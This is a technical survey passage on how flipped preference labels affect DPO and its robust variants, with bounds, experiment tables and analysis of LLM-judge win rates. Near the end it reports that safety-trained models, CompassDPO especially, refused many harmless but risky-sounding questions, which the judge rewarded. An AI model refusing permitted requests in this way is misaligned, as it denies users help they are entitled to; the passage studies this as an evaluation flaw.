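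Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, prove the general result that label smoothing pulls the model's predictions towards 50%. They also show that smoothing makes the gradient vary less from label to label. With no smoothing, the gradient varies but is correct on average for the labels as given. At a smoothing rate of 50%, it doesn't vary with the label at all, so it contains no information about which response the labeller chose. Less variation can be worth some bias when data are scarce. In their simulations of logistic regression, with as few as 50 examples, one form of smoothing gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. That form set a separate rate for each example from its true label probability, which is unknown for real preference data.

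When the flip rate ε is known, robust DPO removes the bias that flipped labels add to the loss, but it makes the gradients noisier. It multiplies the random variation in each pair's gradient by 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at 20% flips and 5 at 40%.

### The price in data

More training pairs can average out this extra variation. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the reward of the trained model falls short of the best achievable. Leaving out a term that their assumptions remove, it has the form

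$$\text{reward gap} \;\le\; \frac{K}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of preference pairs and *d* is the number of model parameters. *K* contains the factors that depend on neither *n* nor ε, such as β and how well the SFT model's responses cover the possible responses. The error bound is proportional to 1/√*n*, so keeping the same bound with noisy labels requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs.

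| Flip rate | Factor on the error bound | Factor on the number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |

By this rule, 10,000 pairs with 40% flips are worth about 400 clean ones. The rule uses the total error rate. A dataset with 25% existing errors needs 4 times as many pairs as a clean one, and injecting 20% random flips raises that to about 11 times.

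These factors come from a theoretical bound, and nobody measured them in a language model. The bound assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that labels flip at random at a known rate. The simple form above also requires a log-linear model, roughly a language model in which only the last layer learns. For a full neural network, the theorem includes another error term that doesn't vanish with more data. Language models usually have far more parameters than there are preference pairs, so the bound on the gap is too loose to predict an actual reward. The ratio between the bounds for noisy and clean data is more useful.

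The theorem compares robust DPO on noisy labels with DPO on clean ones, so it doesn't show that uncorrected DPO would do worse on the same noisy labels.

### When uncorrected DPO is good enough

Im and Li analysed that case. They found experimentally that accuracy can stay high over a wide range of flip rates, and they developed a theory of when to expect this. The theory covers DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic function with a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively. They studied how often a model orders a new pair wrongly after limited training, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. Most earlier theory assumed training until the loss was nearly minimal, which is less realistic for preference training.

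The theory simplifies the task to two kinds of example whose correct answers are opposite, like the two kinds of statement in their experiments. The model represents each example as a point on a sphere in *d* dimensions, where *d* is now the size of the representation. Examples of each kind cluster around their own direction, and a number γ describes how tightly. Given *N* training examples, the theorem allows flip rates up to

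$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

Below this limit, the share of wrongly ordered pairs is, with high probability, at most a constant times exp(−*d*γ²/(5(2 + γ))). Llama-3.1-8B has *d* = 4,096, so at γ = 0.5 the exponent is about −82 and the predicted error is practically zero.

Im and Li therefore predict that random flips do little harm when the examples of each kind cluster tightly, the two clusters lie far apart, there are enough examples, and training stops early. If the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² appears again because here too the correct labels have to outweigh the random flips. As the flip rate approaches 50%, the expected error rises almost linearly towards one half, whatever the data.

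This is consistent with the finding that noisy labels bias DPO, because Im and Li measure only whether the model puts the two responses in the right order. A model that assigns the correct order a probability of 80% instead of 100% still gets it right. The bias shrinks the margins, which can change the text a model writes without changing its accuracy on pairs.

The theorem predicts the shape of the curve better than the amount of data needed. With the constants in its formal version, it guarantees nothing below about ten million examples, even with no flips. Yet in the simulations, moderate noise did little harm to models trained on 2,000 examples. These were linear models trained on points in 512 dimensions, with results averaged over 100 runs per setting.

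Im and Li suggest measuring, before training, how far apart the two kinds of example are in the model's representations, and using a noise-aware method if they are close. The measurement has to use the backbone that will be trained, because the separation varies with the backbone. Im and Li left noise-robust losses to future work, so their results don't show whether a correction such as robust DPO would extend the flat part of the curve.

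### Film reviews with 40% flips

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO with injected flips on a simple task, completing film reviews so that they sound positive. They took the first 20 tokens of reviews from the IMDb dataset and had GPT-2-large, already fine-tuned on such reviews, write four continuations of each. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations from 0 to 1 and served as the truth. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which gave 10,000 training pairs and 2,000 for evaluation. They then flipped 40% of the labels and trained with each loss for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes through the data. The same classifier scored the trained models' reviews:

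| Steps | Clean-label DPO | DPO | Conservative DPO | IPO | SLiC | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Robust DPO matched clean-label DPO at every checkpoint, although 40% of its labels were wrong. By the sample-size factor, its 10,000 noisy pairs are equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which may be plenty for a task this easy. Clean-label DPO reached 0.99 by the first checkpoint, after at most 3,200 pairs. Because 0.99 is nearly the maximum score, the test can't show how much robust DPO would lose on a harder task.

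Conservative DPO did worse than uncorrected DPO, as expected from their stopping points. At 40% flips, DPO stops at a model probability of 60%, and conservative DPO at 52%. With this experiment's β of 0.1, DPO stops when the odds of the better review over the worse one are 58 times their value under the SFT model, while conservative DPO stops at only 2.2 times that value.

A lower β would let conservative DPO move further from the SFT model before stopping. At β = 0.02, the same 52% would correspond to a 55-fold change in the odds. The researchers used β = 0.1 for the whole DPO family, which may suit robust DPO better and explain some of its lead. Tuning β separately for each loss would have made the comparison fairer.

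The table shows one result per loss at each checkpoint, and the published "±" values measure variation between individual reviews, not between training runs. DPO's value, 0.32, is what one would get if 88% of reviews scored 1 and the rest scored 0. DPO's fall from 0.93 to 0.72 and recovery to 0.88 suggest that training was unstable, perhaps partly because the learning rate, 0.001, was about 300 times the one Im and Li used for Llama-3.1-8B. The gap of 0.05 between DPO and conservative DPO is therefore weak evidence by itself, but robust DPO's lead at all five checkpoints is stronger evidence.

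The methods ranked differently when the researchers applied the corrections to a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. The result was 0.78 with no correction, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss.

### Dialogue with no injected flips

The second test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The researchers injected no flips and relied on the errors already in the data. They trained robust DPO with assumed flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40% and compared how accurately each model ordered labelled pairs from part of the test set. The 10% setting did best, and they used the same rate for conservative DPO.

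The score is how much a model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses improves on the SFT model's win rate against them. Llama-2-13B-chat judged the responses of GPT-2-large, and GPT-4 judged those of Llama-2-7B.

| Training | GPT-2-large, judged by Llama-2-13B-chat | Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 18.3 | 39.2 |
| Robust DPO | 24.3 | 51.2 |

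The methods rank in the same order for both backbones, with conservative DPO again last. The gains are larger for Llama-2-7B, but the judge changed along with the backbone, so this doesn't show that bigger models benefit more.

Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO significantly better in both cases, but they report no error bars for the gains. The table gives the gains in per cent, which could mean percentage points or relative improvement. If they are percentage points and the test used 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates near 50% would be about 3 points. Robust DPO's lead of 2.1 for GPT-2-large could easily be due to chance, and its lead of 5.4 for Llama-2-7B would be suggestive. Robust DPO also had a small advantage in tuning, because the researchers chose the assumed flip rate using robust DPO's results and not conservative DPO's.

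The test shows only that, on these data, assuming a 10% flip rate did no visible harm and may have helped. It shows little about how robust DPO behaves as noise increases. Measuring that would require training at several injected flip rates, as later comparisons do with robust DPO as a baseline.

### If the flip rate is unknown

Robust DPO needs the total label error rate, which nobody knows. Even an experimenter who flips labels deliberately knows only the injected flip rate. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes a widely used training library, the user still has to pass an assumed flip rate between 0 and 0.5 for either correction. Both corrections use the same setting, `label_smoothing`, even though the robust loss smooths in the opposite direction.

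Chowdhury and colleagues reply that one can tune the rate by cross-validation, that is, by trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. Held-out labels contain errors too, but random errors don't spoil the comparison of accuracies. If a model orders a share *q* of pairs correctly, its expected accuracy on noisy labels is

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,q$$

This rises with *q*, so the better model still tends to score higher, but the differences between models shrink. With 20% errors, a true difference of 5 points appears as 3 points, and detecting it takes more held-out pairs.

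A bigger difficulty is that accuracy depends little on the assumed flip rate. With plenty of data, DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO all rank pairs correctly on average and differ mainly in the size of their margins. The rate that gives the best accuracy may therefore just suit a particular training run, so the choice of 10% in the dialogue test isn't evidence that 10% of Anthropic's labels are wrong. Comparing the ordinary DPO loss on held-out noisy labels would be no better, because with enough data that loss is lowest for a model that reproduces the noise.

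The cost of a wrong rate follows from the formulas. Let ε be the true error rate, ε̂ the assumed one and *p* the probability that a label free of flips would favour a given response. With enough data, robust DPO moves the model's probability towards

$$\frac{\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p - \hat\varepsilon}{1-2\hat\varepsilon}$$

If this exceeds 100%, the model never reaches a stopping point and the margin keeps growing. For a true error rate of 20%, the results are:

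| Assumed rate | Clear pair (*p* = 100%) | Uncertain pair (*p* = 75%) | Variation in gradients, relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 80% | 65% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 88% | 69% | 1.25 |
| 20% (correct) | 100% | 75% | 1.7 |
| 30% | No stopping point | 88% | 2.5 |
| 40% | No stopping point | No stopping point | 5.0 |

Assuming too low a rate corrects only part of the bias but adds less variation than the full correction. Assuming too high a rate makes the model overconfident on uncertain pairs and adds more variation. Someone who believes the error rate is between 10 and 30% therefore has reason to choose a value near the lower end. For conservative DPO, any positive rate moves the stopping point further towards 50%, so a high guess makes the model underconfident.

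Huang and colleagues note that people usually choose the smoothing rate by rule of thumb, and argue that it should depend on how certain each label is. Their method estimates this during training by tracking how often labels disagree with the model at each level of the model's confidence. More recently, *RE-PO* applies a similar idea to label errors. It uses expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure for estimating hidden quantities, to infer the probability that each label is correct, so the user doesn't have to supply one rate for the whole dataset.

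## What a win rate against a reference response measures

The measured damage from label flips depends on how an evaluator counts wins. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), researchers trained Google's PaLM 2-XS with DPO on Plasma Plan, a dataset of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a movie. They flipped 0 to 30% of the labels and compared each trained model's plans with those of a larger model, PaLM 2-L, on 861 test goals. An instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L acted as judge. From the same judgments they calculated two win rates:

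| Score | SFT model | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary win rate | 47.7 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Percentage win rate | 48.9 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

Between 10 and 30% flips, the binary win rate fell by 3.5 points and the percentage win rate by 2.1.

For each goal *i*, the judge gives a probability *p*ᵢ that the trained model's plan is better than the reference, averaged over both orders of presentation. The binary score counts how many of the *N* probabilities reach one half, and the percentage score averages them:

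$$\text{binary} = \frac{\text{number of goals with } p_i \ge 0.5}{N}, \qquad \text{percentage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

If the judge gives the trained model a 0.6 probability of beating the reference on every goal, the binary win rate is 100% and the percentage win rate is 60%. If label flips then lower every probability to 0.52, the binary win rate stays at 100% and the percentage win rate drops by 8 points. If every probability falls further to 0.49, the binary win rate drops to zero.

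Label flips lowered DPO's binary score by more points than its percentage score, but by a smaller share of its lead over the SFT model. Without flips, DPO led the SFT model by 35.4 points on the binary score and 15.0 on the percentage score. At 30% flips, it had lost 10% of its lead on the binary score and 16% on the percentage score. Both scores may understate the damage, because the researchers used whichever of the last four checkpoints rated best against PaLM 2-L's responses. They trained only one model per setting.

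### What 50% means for each reference

With either score, what 50% says about the training depends on the reference:

| Reference response | What 50% means | Where the score runs out of room |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's chosen response | The model writes as well as the responses that labellers picked | Near 100%, if the backbone is stronger than the writers of the data |
| The SFT model's output | Preference training brought no net gain | Near 100%, on easy tasks |
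| An older model's output | The model has caught up with the older one | Near 100%, for most newer backbones |
| A benchmark's baseline | The model has caught up with the baseline | Near 0% for small models, near 100% for very strong ones |
| Clean-label DPO's output | The flips did no net harm | Near 0%, if flips ruin the model |

An SFT reference isolates the effect of preference training, but it changes with the backbone and fine-tuning recipe. Two papers that both report a 70% win rate against their own SFT models may have started from very different levels. A fixed outside reference allows comparison between backbones, but part of the score then comes from abilities the model had before preference training.

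AlpacaEval, the best-known benchmark with a fixed baseline, has 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) defines its win rate as the expected probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model to the baseline, expressed as a percentage. The first version used text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, as the baseline, while AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) leaves its models' win rates against GPT-4 Turbo out of the main text because the change of baseline made them too close together. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates against two references, GPT-4 and the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

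Clean-label DPO is the most direct reference for a flip experiment, since the win-rate curve then starts at 50% by construction. The win rate measures only the harm from flips, not how good the clean-label model was. Two tests from 2026, described in a later section, use this reference.

### The chosen response as reference

Many flip experiments use the chosen response as the reference because every preference dataset already has one. But it is only the better of two responses, and both may be poor. In a safety dataset, for example, it may be the less harmful of two harmful answers.

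It may also be the worse of the two, if the label is wrong. Let *a* be the existing error rate in the test data, *w*₁ the model's win rate against the truly better responses and *w*₂ its win rate against the worse ones. If errors are independent of how well the model does, the measured win rate is

$$w = (1-a)\,w_1 + a\,w_2$$

A model that beats 40% of the better responses and 70% of the worse ones scores 47.5% instead of 40% when a quarter of the test labels are wrong. Wrong test labels raise the whole curve and flatten it slightly, but don't reverse its direction.

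Flipping the test labels along with the training labels would be a mistake, because it would raise the win rate by making the references worse. With 25% existing errors and 30% injected flips, the total error rate is 40%, and the same model would score 52%, a rise of 4.5 points. *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by flipping only the training labels.

A strong model may beat most chosen responses before any preference training. Liu and colleagues tested this on PKU-SafeRLHF, whose pairs carry labels for which response is safer, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, beat the chosen responses in 69.1% of comparisons before training on the dataset. Fine-tuning it to imitate those responses lowered its win rate to 25.1%. Perfect imitation would have given about 50% with an unbiased judge, so either the model imitated the responses badly or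 the judge favoured the reference responses. Their own preference-training method raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate to 90.2%, which leaves less than 10 points for further improvement.

### The same loss counts for less near 0 and 100%

The Bradley-Terry model shows how much a win rate should move. Let *s* be the trained model's reward minus the reference's, so that the win rate is *w* = σ(*s*). Differentiating gives

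$$\frac{dw}{ds} = w(1-w), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta w \approx w(1-w)\,\Delta s$$

A small loss of quality lowers the win rate by 0.25 times its size at 50%, but by only 0.09 times its size at 90%. For a loss of 0.4 reward units, the exact results are:

| Win rate before | Win rate after | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 85.8% | 4.2 |
| 75% | 66.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 40.1% | 9.9 |
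| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 |

A method that starts at a 90% win rate can therefore have a flatter curve than one that starts at 60%, even if label flips reduce the quality of both by the same amount. Converting win rates to log-odds, ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)), removes this effect because the log-odds equal *s* under this model.

The summarisation results in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* illustrate this without any flips. The researchers compared one SFT model and one DPO model with three sets of reference summaries, using 1,000 test posts and the binary score:

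| Reference summary | SFT model | DPO | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen summary | 54.6 | 63.0 | 8.4 | 0.35 |
| PaLM 2-L | 16.2 | 22.9 | 6.7 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2.9 | 0.60 |

Measured in percentage points, DPO's gain in win rate seems three times as large against the dataset's summaries as against GPT-4's. Measured in log-odds, the gain against GPT-4's summaries is larger, but its margin of error is about 0.4, so all three gains could be equal. The choice of reference alone may explain why one gain looks large and another small.

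A test can also be insensitive when the overall win rate is near 50%, because the derivative applies to each prompt separately. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of winning on half the prompts and a 1% chance on the rest. Its overall win rate is 50%, but a small quality loss on every prompt lowers that rate by only about 0.01 times the size of the loss.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how many prompts don't help distinguish the models being compared. They used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of 750 difficult or creative prompts. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, beat all the other models on about 500 prompts, so those prompts couldn't help rank the others. The researchers also compared the ranking each reference produced with the ranking from all pairwise comparisons,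 using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings. The value was 0.96 with the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as the reference and 0.82 with o3. Very weak references also gave poor agreement.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a mid-strength reference for leaderboards, and comparing directly against a natural baseline where one exists. In a flip experiment, that baseline is the model trained with no injected flips.

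### Judges make mistakes too

A wrong verdict affects the win rate much as a wrong label affects training. Let θ be the true win rate, *q*₁ the probability that the judge recognises a real win and *q*₀ the probability that it recognises a real loss. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the expected measured win rate is

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If the judge errs at random at the same rate *e* in both cases, this becomes

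$$p = e + (1-2e)\,\theta$$

As with accuracy on noisy held-out labels, differences between models shrink by the factor 1 − 2*e*.

The Plasma Plan study allows a rough estimate of *e*. People compared 861 pairs of plans by PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5, and the study's judge agreed with the human verdict on 81.3% of them. The people and the judge each gave PaLM 2-L a win rate of about 51%, even though they disagreed on 161 pairs. The matching win rates are weak evidence that the judge is accurate, because errors in both directions cancel when two models are about equally good. If all the disagreements were random judge errors, the measured difference between two models would be 0.63 times the true difference, and detecting it would take about two and a half times as many prompts as with an error-free judge.

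That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the disagreements must be human errors. If the judge made random errors on 18.7% of all pairs, regardless of difficulty, no measured win rate could exceed 81.3%, yet one method in the study scored 86.9% on a variant of the dataset. The judge presumably errs less on clear comparisons. The high score may also reflect the judge's own preferences, since it had labelled the training pairs.

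If *q*₀ and *q*₁ are known, one can solve the formula for θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the result:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In practice, an evaluator has to estimate both rates from a sample of human verdicts, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tested the correction on comparisons between real models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the uncorrected win rate for Claude 4 Opus was too high, but the corrected one had a confidence interval too wide to be of much use. Other ways of combining human and AI verdicts gave narrower intervals that still contained the true value.

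A judge with constant error rates is a minor problem for a sensitivity curve, because it flattens the curve without changing the order of the points. The order can change too if the judge's errors depend on features of the responses that label flips alter, such as length.

Some judges favour whichever response they read first. If a judge picks the first response regardless of content on a fraction *k* of prompts, a model whose output always comes second has a measured win rate of (1 − *k*)θ. At *k* = 20%, a model equal to the reference scores 40%. Averaging over both orders, as in the Plasma Plan study, brings that model back to 50%, but measured differences are still smaller than the true ones.

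Judges tend to prefer longer answers. If the chosen responses in a dataset are longer on average, DPO makes the model's answers longer as well as better, and label flips weaken both effects. AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate to account for the judge's preference for length. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two outputs. The evaluator then sets this difference to zero and averages the predictions. Controlling for length raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

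The length adjustment only works if a model's answers vary in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model always writes more than the baseline, nobody can tell from the data how good its answers would be at the baseline's length. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

**Inconsistent rankings.** A judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In that case, a model's rank depends on which opponent serves as the reference. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Xu, Ruis and colleagues counted such cycles on AlpacaEval for four sets of three models. As the judge, GPT-4 Turbo produced cycles on 4 to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 21 to 23%. Deciding each of the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was barely more consistent than chance.

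With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common when all three models were about equally good, as models trained at neighbouring flip rates usually are. But Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models when GPT-4 Turbo read every pair in both orders and the results were averaged over all instructions. The size of a win rate still varied with the baseline in ways that a single quality score per model can't explain.

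### How many prompts a comparison needs

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of prompts. Without ties, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{N}}$$

For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±4.4 points with 500 prompts, ±3.5 with AlpacaEval's 805 and ±2.2 with 2,000. The margin for the difference between two independent win rates is about 1.4 times as large, or ±6.2 points with 500 prompts each. Many of the win-rate differences reported between neighbouring flip rates in this literature are smaller than that.

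Using the same prompts for both models reduces the margin of error, because only prompts with different verdicts contribute to the difference. If the verdicts differ on a fifth of 500 prompts, the margin for the difference is about 3.9 points instead of 6.2. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that a benchmark needs 617 informative prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a difference when one model does better on 55% of them and the other on 45%. With o3 as the reference, only 45% of prompts were informative, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts in total, almost twice the size of Arena-Hard v2.0.

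The margin of error is smaller near 100%, but the drop in win rate caused by a given loss of quality shrinks faster, so detecting the same small loss takes 2.8 times as many prompts at a win rate of 90% as at 50%. These margins don't include the variation between training runs, which more test prompts can't reduce.

### SimPO on two benchmarks

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) report three win rates for the same flip experiment in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*. They used SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response to lead by a fixed margin. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model they trained, generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed the preference pair, so few labels contradicted that model's scores before any were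 flipped.

AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard both used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 also used GPT-4 Turbo's responses as the baseline, while Arena-Hard used an older GPT-4's responses to its 500 prompts.

| Score | Before SimPO | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | Share of gain lost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.3 | 29.3 | 26.2 | 24.5 | 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 16.0 | 30.8 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 32% |
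| Arena-Hard | 13.1 | 20.7 | 20.0 | 18.7 | 26% |

At 20% flips, the raw and length-controlled scores had fallen by almost the same number of points, but SimPO had originally gained 14.8 points on the raw score and 8.0 after length control. If the length adjustment is right, nearly half the raw gain came from longer answers. The flips seem to have left much of the gain from longer answers intact while removing over half of the rest.

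The 2.0-point drop on Arena-Hard could be chance, because the 95% interval without flips extends about 2 points either way. The share of the gain lost could be anything from zero to about 60%. On AlpacaEval 2, the standard error without flips was 1.4 points. The 4.7-point drop at 20% flips is larger than sampling error would usually produce, but the 2.2-point drop at 10% isn't. Sun and colleagues also observed that results on both benchmarks depend on settings such as AlpacaEval's software version.

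They conclude that their method, γ-SimPO, handles flipped data better. It sets a separate margin for each pair, which is lower when the two responses have similar scores. Its average over the three win rates was higher than SimPO's at every flip rate, but the lead shrank from 2.1 points without flips to 1.6 at a 20% flip rate, because γ-SimPO's average fell by 4.3 points and SimPO's by 3.8. The results support the claim that γ-SimPO is a better method at these flip rates, but they give no sign that it is less sensitive to flips.

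In their comparison with robust DPO, Sun and colleagues print the label-smoothing loss of conservative DPO, which has the opposite effect on the margins from robust DPO. If their code matches the printed formula, their "robust" baseline is conservative DPO.

### A safety measure beside the win rate

Liu and colleagues measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer, in addition to its win rate against the chosen response. This rate needs no reference response. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on PKU-SafeRLHF with 0 to 30% flips, and two separate safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The results for DPO were:

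| Measure | Before training | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 40.2 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| Unsafe answers, MD-Judge | 73.3 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 66.3 | 69.1 |
| Unsafe answers, Nemotron | 26.9 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 23.9 | 25.2 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO lost 2.4 of the 4.1 points it had gained in win rate, or about 60%. By either safety classifier, it lost about three quarters of its gain. DPO can look robust if the 2.4-point loss isn't compared with the original gain.

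The safety measure also gave clearer evidence from fewer data points. The rise in unsafe answers, as classified by MD-Judge, is about five standard errors, based on 798 prompts. The fall in the win rate is about two standard errors, based on 2,989 comparisons, and even that overstates the evidence because the comparisons repeat the same 798 prompts. The small rise in the win rate at 10% flips is well within sampling error.

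The absolute rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on the safety classifier. MD-Judge flagged three times as many unsafe answers as Nemotron did on the same clean-label model. But the two classifiers give much closer estimates of how much of the gain the flips removed.

Counting lost points would also rank the methods in the wrong order. CompassDPO, the researchers' own method, reduces the influence of pairs whose labels conflict with the model's current margins and limits the effect of pairs with very high loss. Its win rate fell from 59.9 to 55.1%, or 4.8 points, twice as many as DPO lost. Yet it kept three quarters of its gain over the untrained backbone, and with 30% of labels flipped it still did better than DPO with none flipped. Robust DPO lost only 3.6 points, but that was more than half of its gain. The share of CompassDPO's answers that MD-Judge rated unsafe rose from 13.0 to 22.1%.

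The win rates in this test have two weaknesses. GPT-4.1 mini always read the dataset's response first and had to choose a winner, so any position bias remains in the scores. The judge's instructions also favour answers that refuse to provide harmful content, so a model can win by refusing even a harmless question. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B on harmless questions that sound risky, all the safety-trained versions refused many of them. CompassDPO refused more often than DPO, so some of its higher win rate may come from refusals.

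## The same flips on two backbones: ROPO on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B

Comparing separate papers can't show whether some backbones tolerate flipped labels better than others, because the papers usually differ in dataset, reference and judge as well as backbone. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B on the same three datasets with the same shares of flipped labels. Both models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters. The study was designed to test ROPO (robust preference optimization), which combines a new loss, a filter and newly generated pairs, but it also included ordinary DPO on both backbones.

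### How ROPO works

DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−*m*), which approaches 1 as the model grows more confident that the label is wrong. Once the model has begun to learn the true preferences, DPO therefore gives its largest weights to many of the flipped pairs it should ignore.

ROPO adds a bounded term to the DPO loss *L(m)*:

$$L_{\text{ROPO}}(m) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[L(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

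The added term, σ(−*m*), is the probability that the model gives to the opposite of the label. It can't exceed 1, whereas *L(m)* has no upper limit. The resulting weight on a pair's gradient is

$$w(m) = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

The fraction in front scales the largest weight to 1, and α sets how much the bounded term counts. At α = 14, the value in the main tests, the weights are:

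| Margin as labelled | DPO weight | ROPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.31 |

Suppose the model favours the better response by a margin of 2. A flipped label on this pair gets 7.4 times the weight of a correct one under DPO, compared with 1.5 times under ROPO. With 20% flips, DPO's net push on such pairs is towards the worse response (0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.88 = −0.08), while ROPO's is still towards the better one (0.8 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.20). The drawback is that ROPO also gives less weight to correctly labelled pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

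ROPO's second component is a filter that ranks all pairs by loss partway through training and drops the 20% with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues derive it from a more general problem, in which each pair has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights must add up to 80% of the number of pairs. They prove in their first theorem that the best weights are all 0 or 1, so the solution is to keep the pairs with the lowest loss.

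The filter removes 20% of the pairs whatever the flip rate. With 40% flips, even if every removed pair were a flipped one, 20 of every 80 remaining pairs (25%) would still be flipped. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed share can remove too much or too little.

Finally, ROPO replaces each dropped pair so that one bad label doesn't remove a prompt from the data. The model writes three new responses to the prompt, and ROPO pairs each of the two original responses with each new one, always labelling the original as chosen. It then adds the pair with the lowest loss to the data.

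No person or outside model checks these new labels. They are correct only if the dataset's responses are better than the model's own, which may often be false. On TL;DR, GPT-4 preferred the summaries of the finished ROPO models to the dataset's chosen summaries at least three quarters of the time.

### What the theorems show

Liang and colleagues' second theorem confirms that flips pull DPO's stopping points towards 50%. On clear pairs, the stopping point drops to 80% when 20% of labels are flipped and to 60% when 40% are.

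The bounded term doesn't have this problem, because its values for a label and for the opposite label always add up to 1. Its average over random flips at rate ε is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)$$

Flip rates below 50% shift and shrink this loss but leave its minimum in the same place. At that minimum, the model gives a probability of 100% to whichever response the majority prefers, whether the majority is 95% or 55%. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to soften this, because they worry about models that discriminate against minorities.

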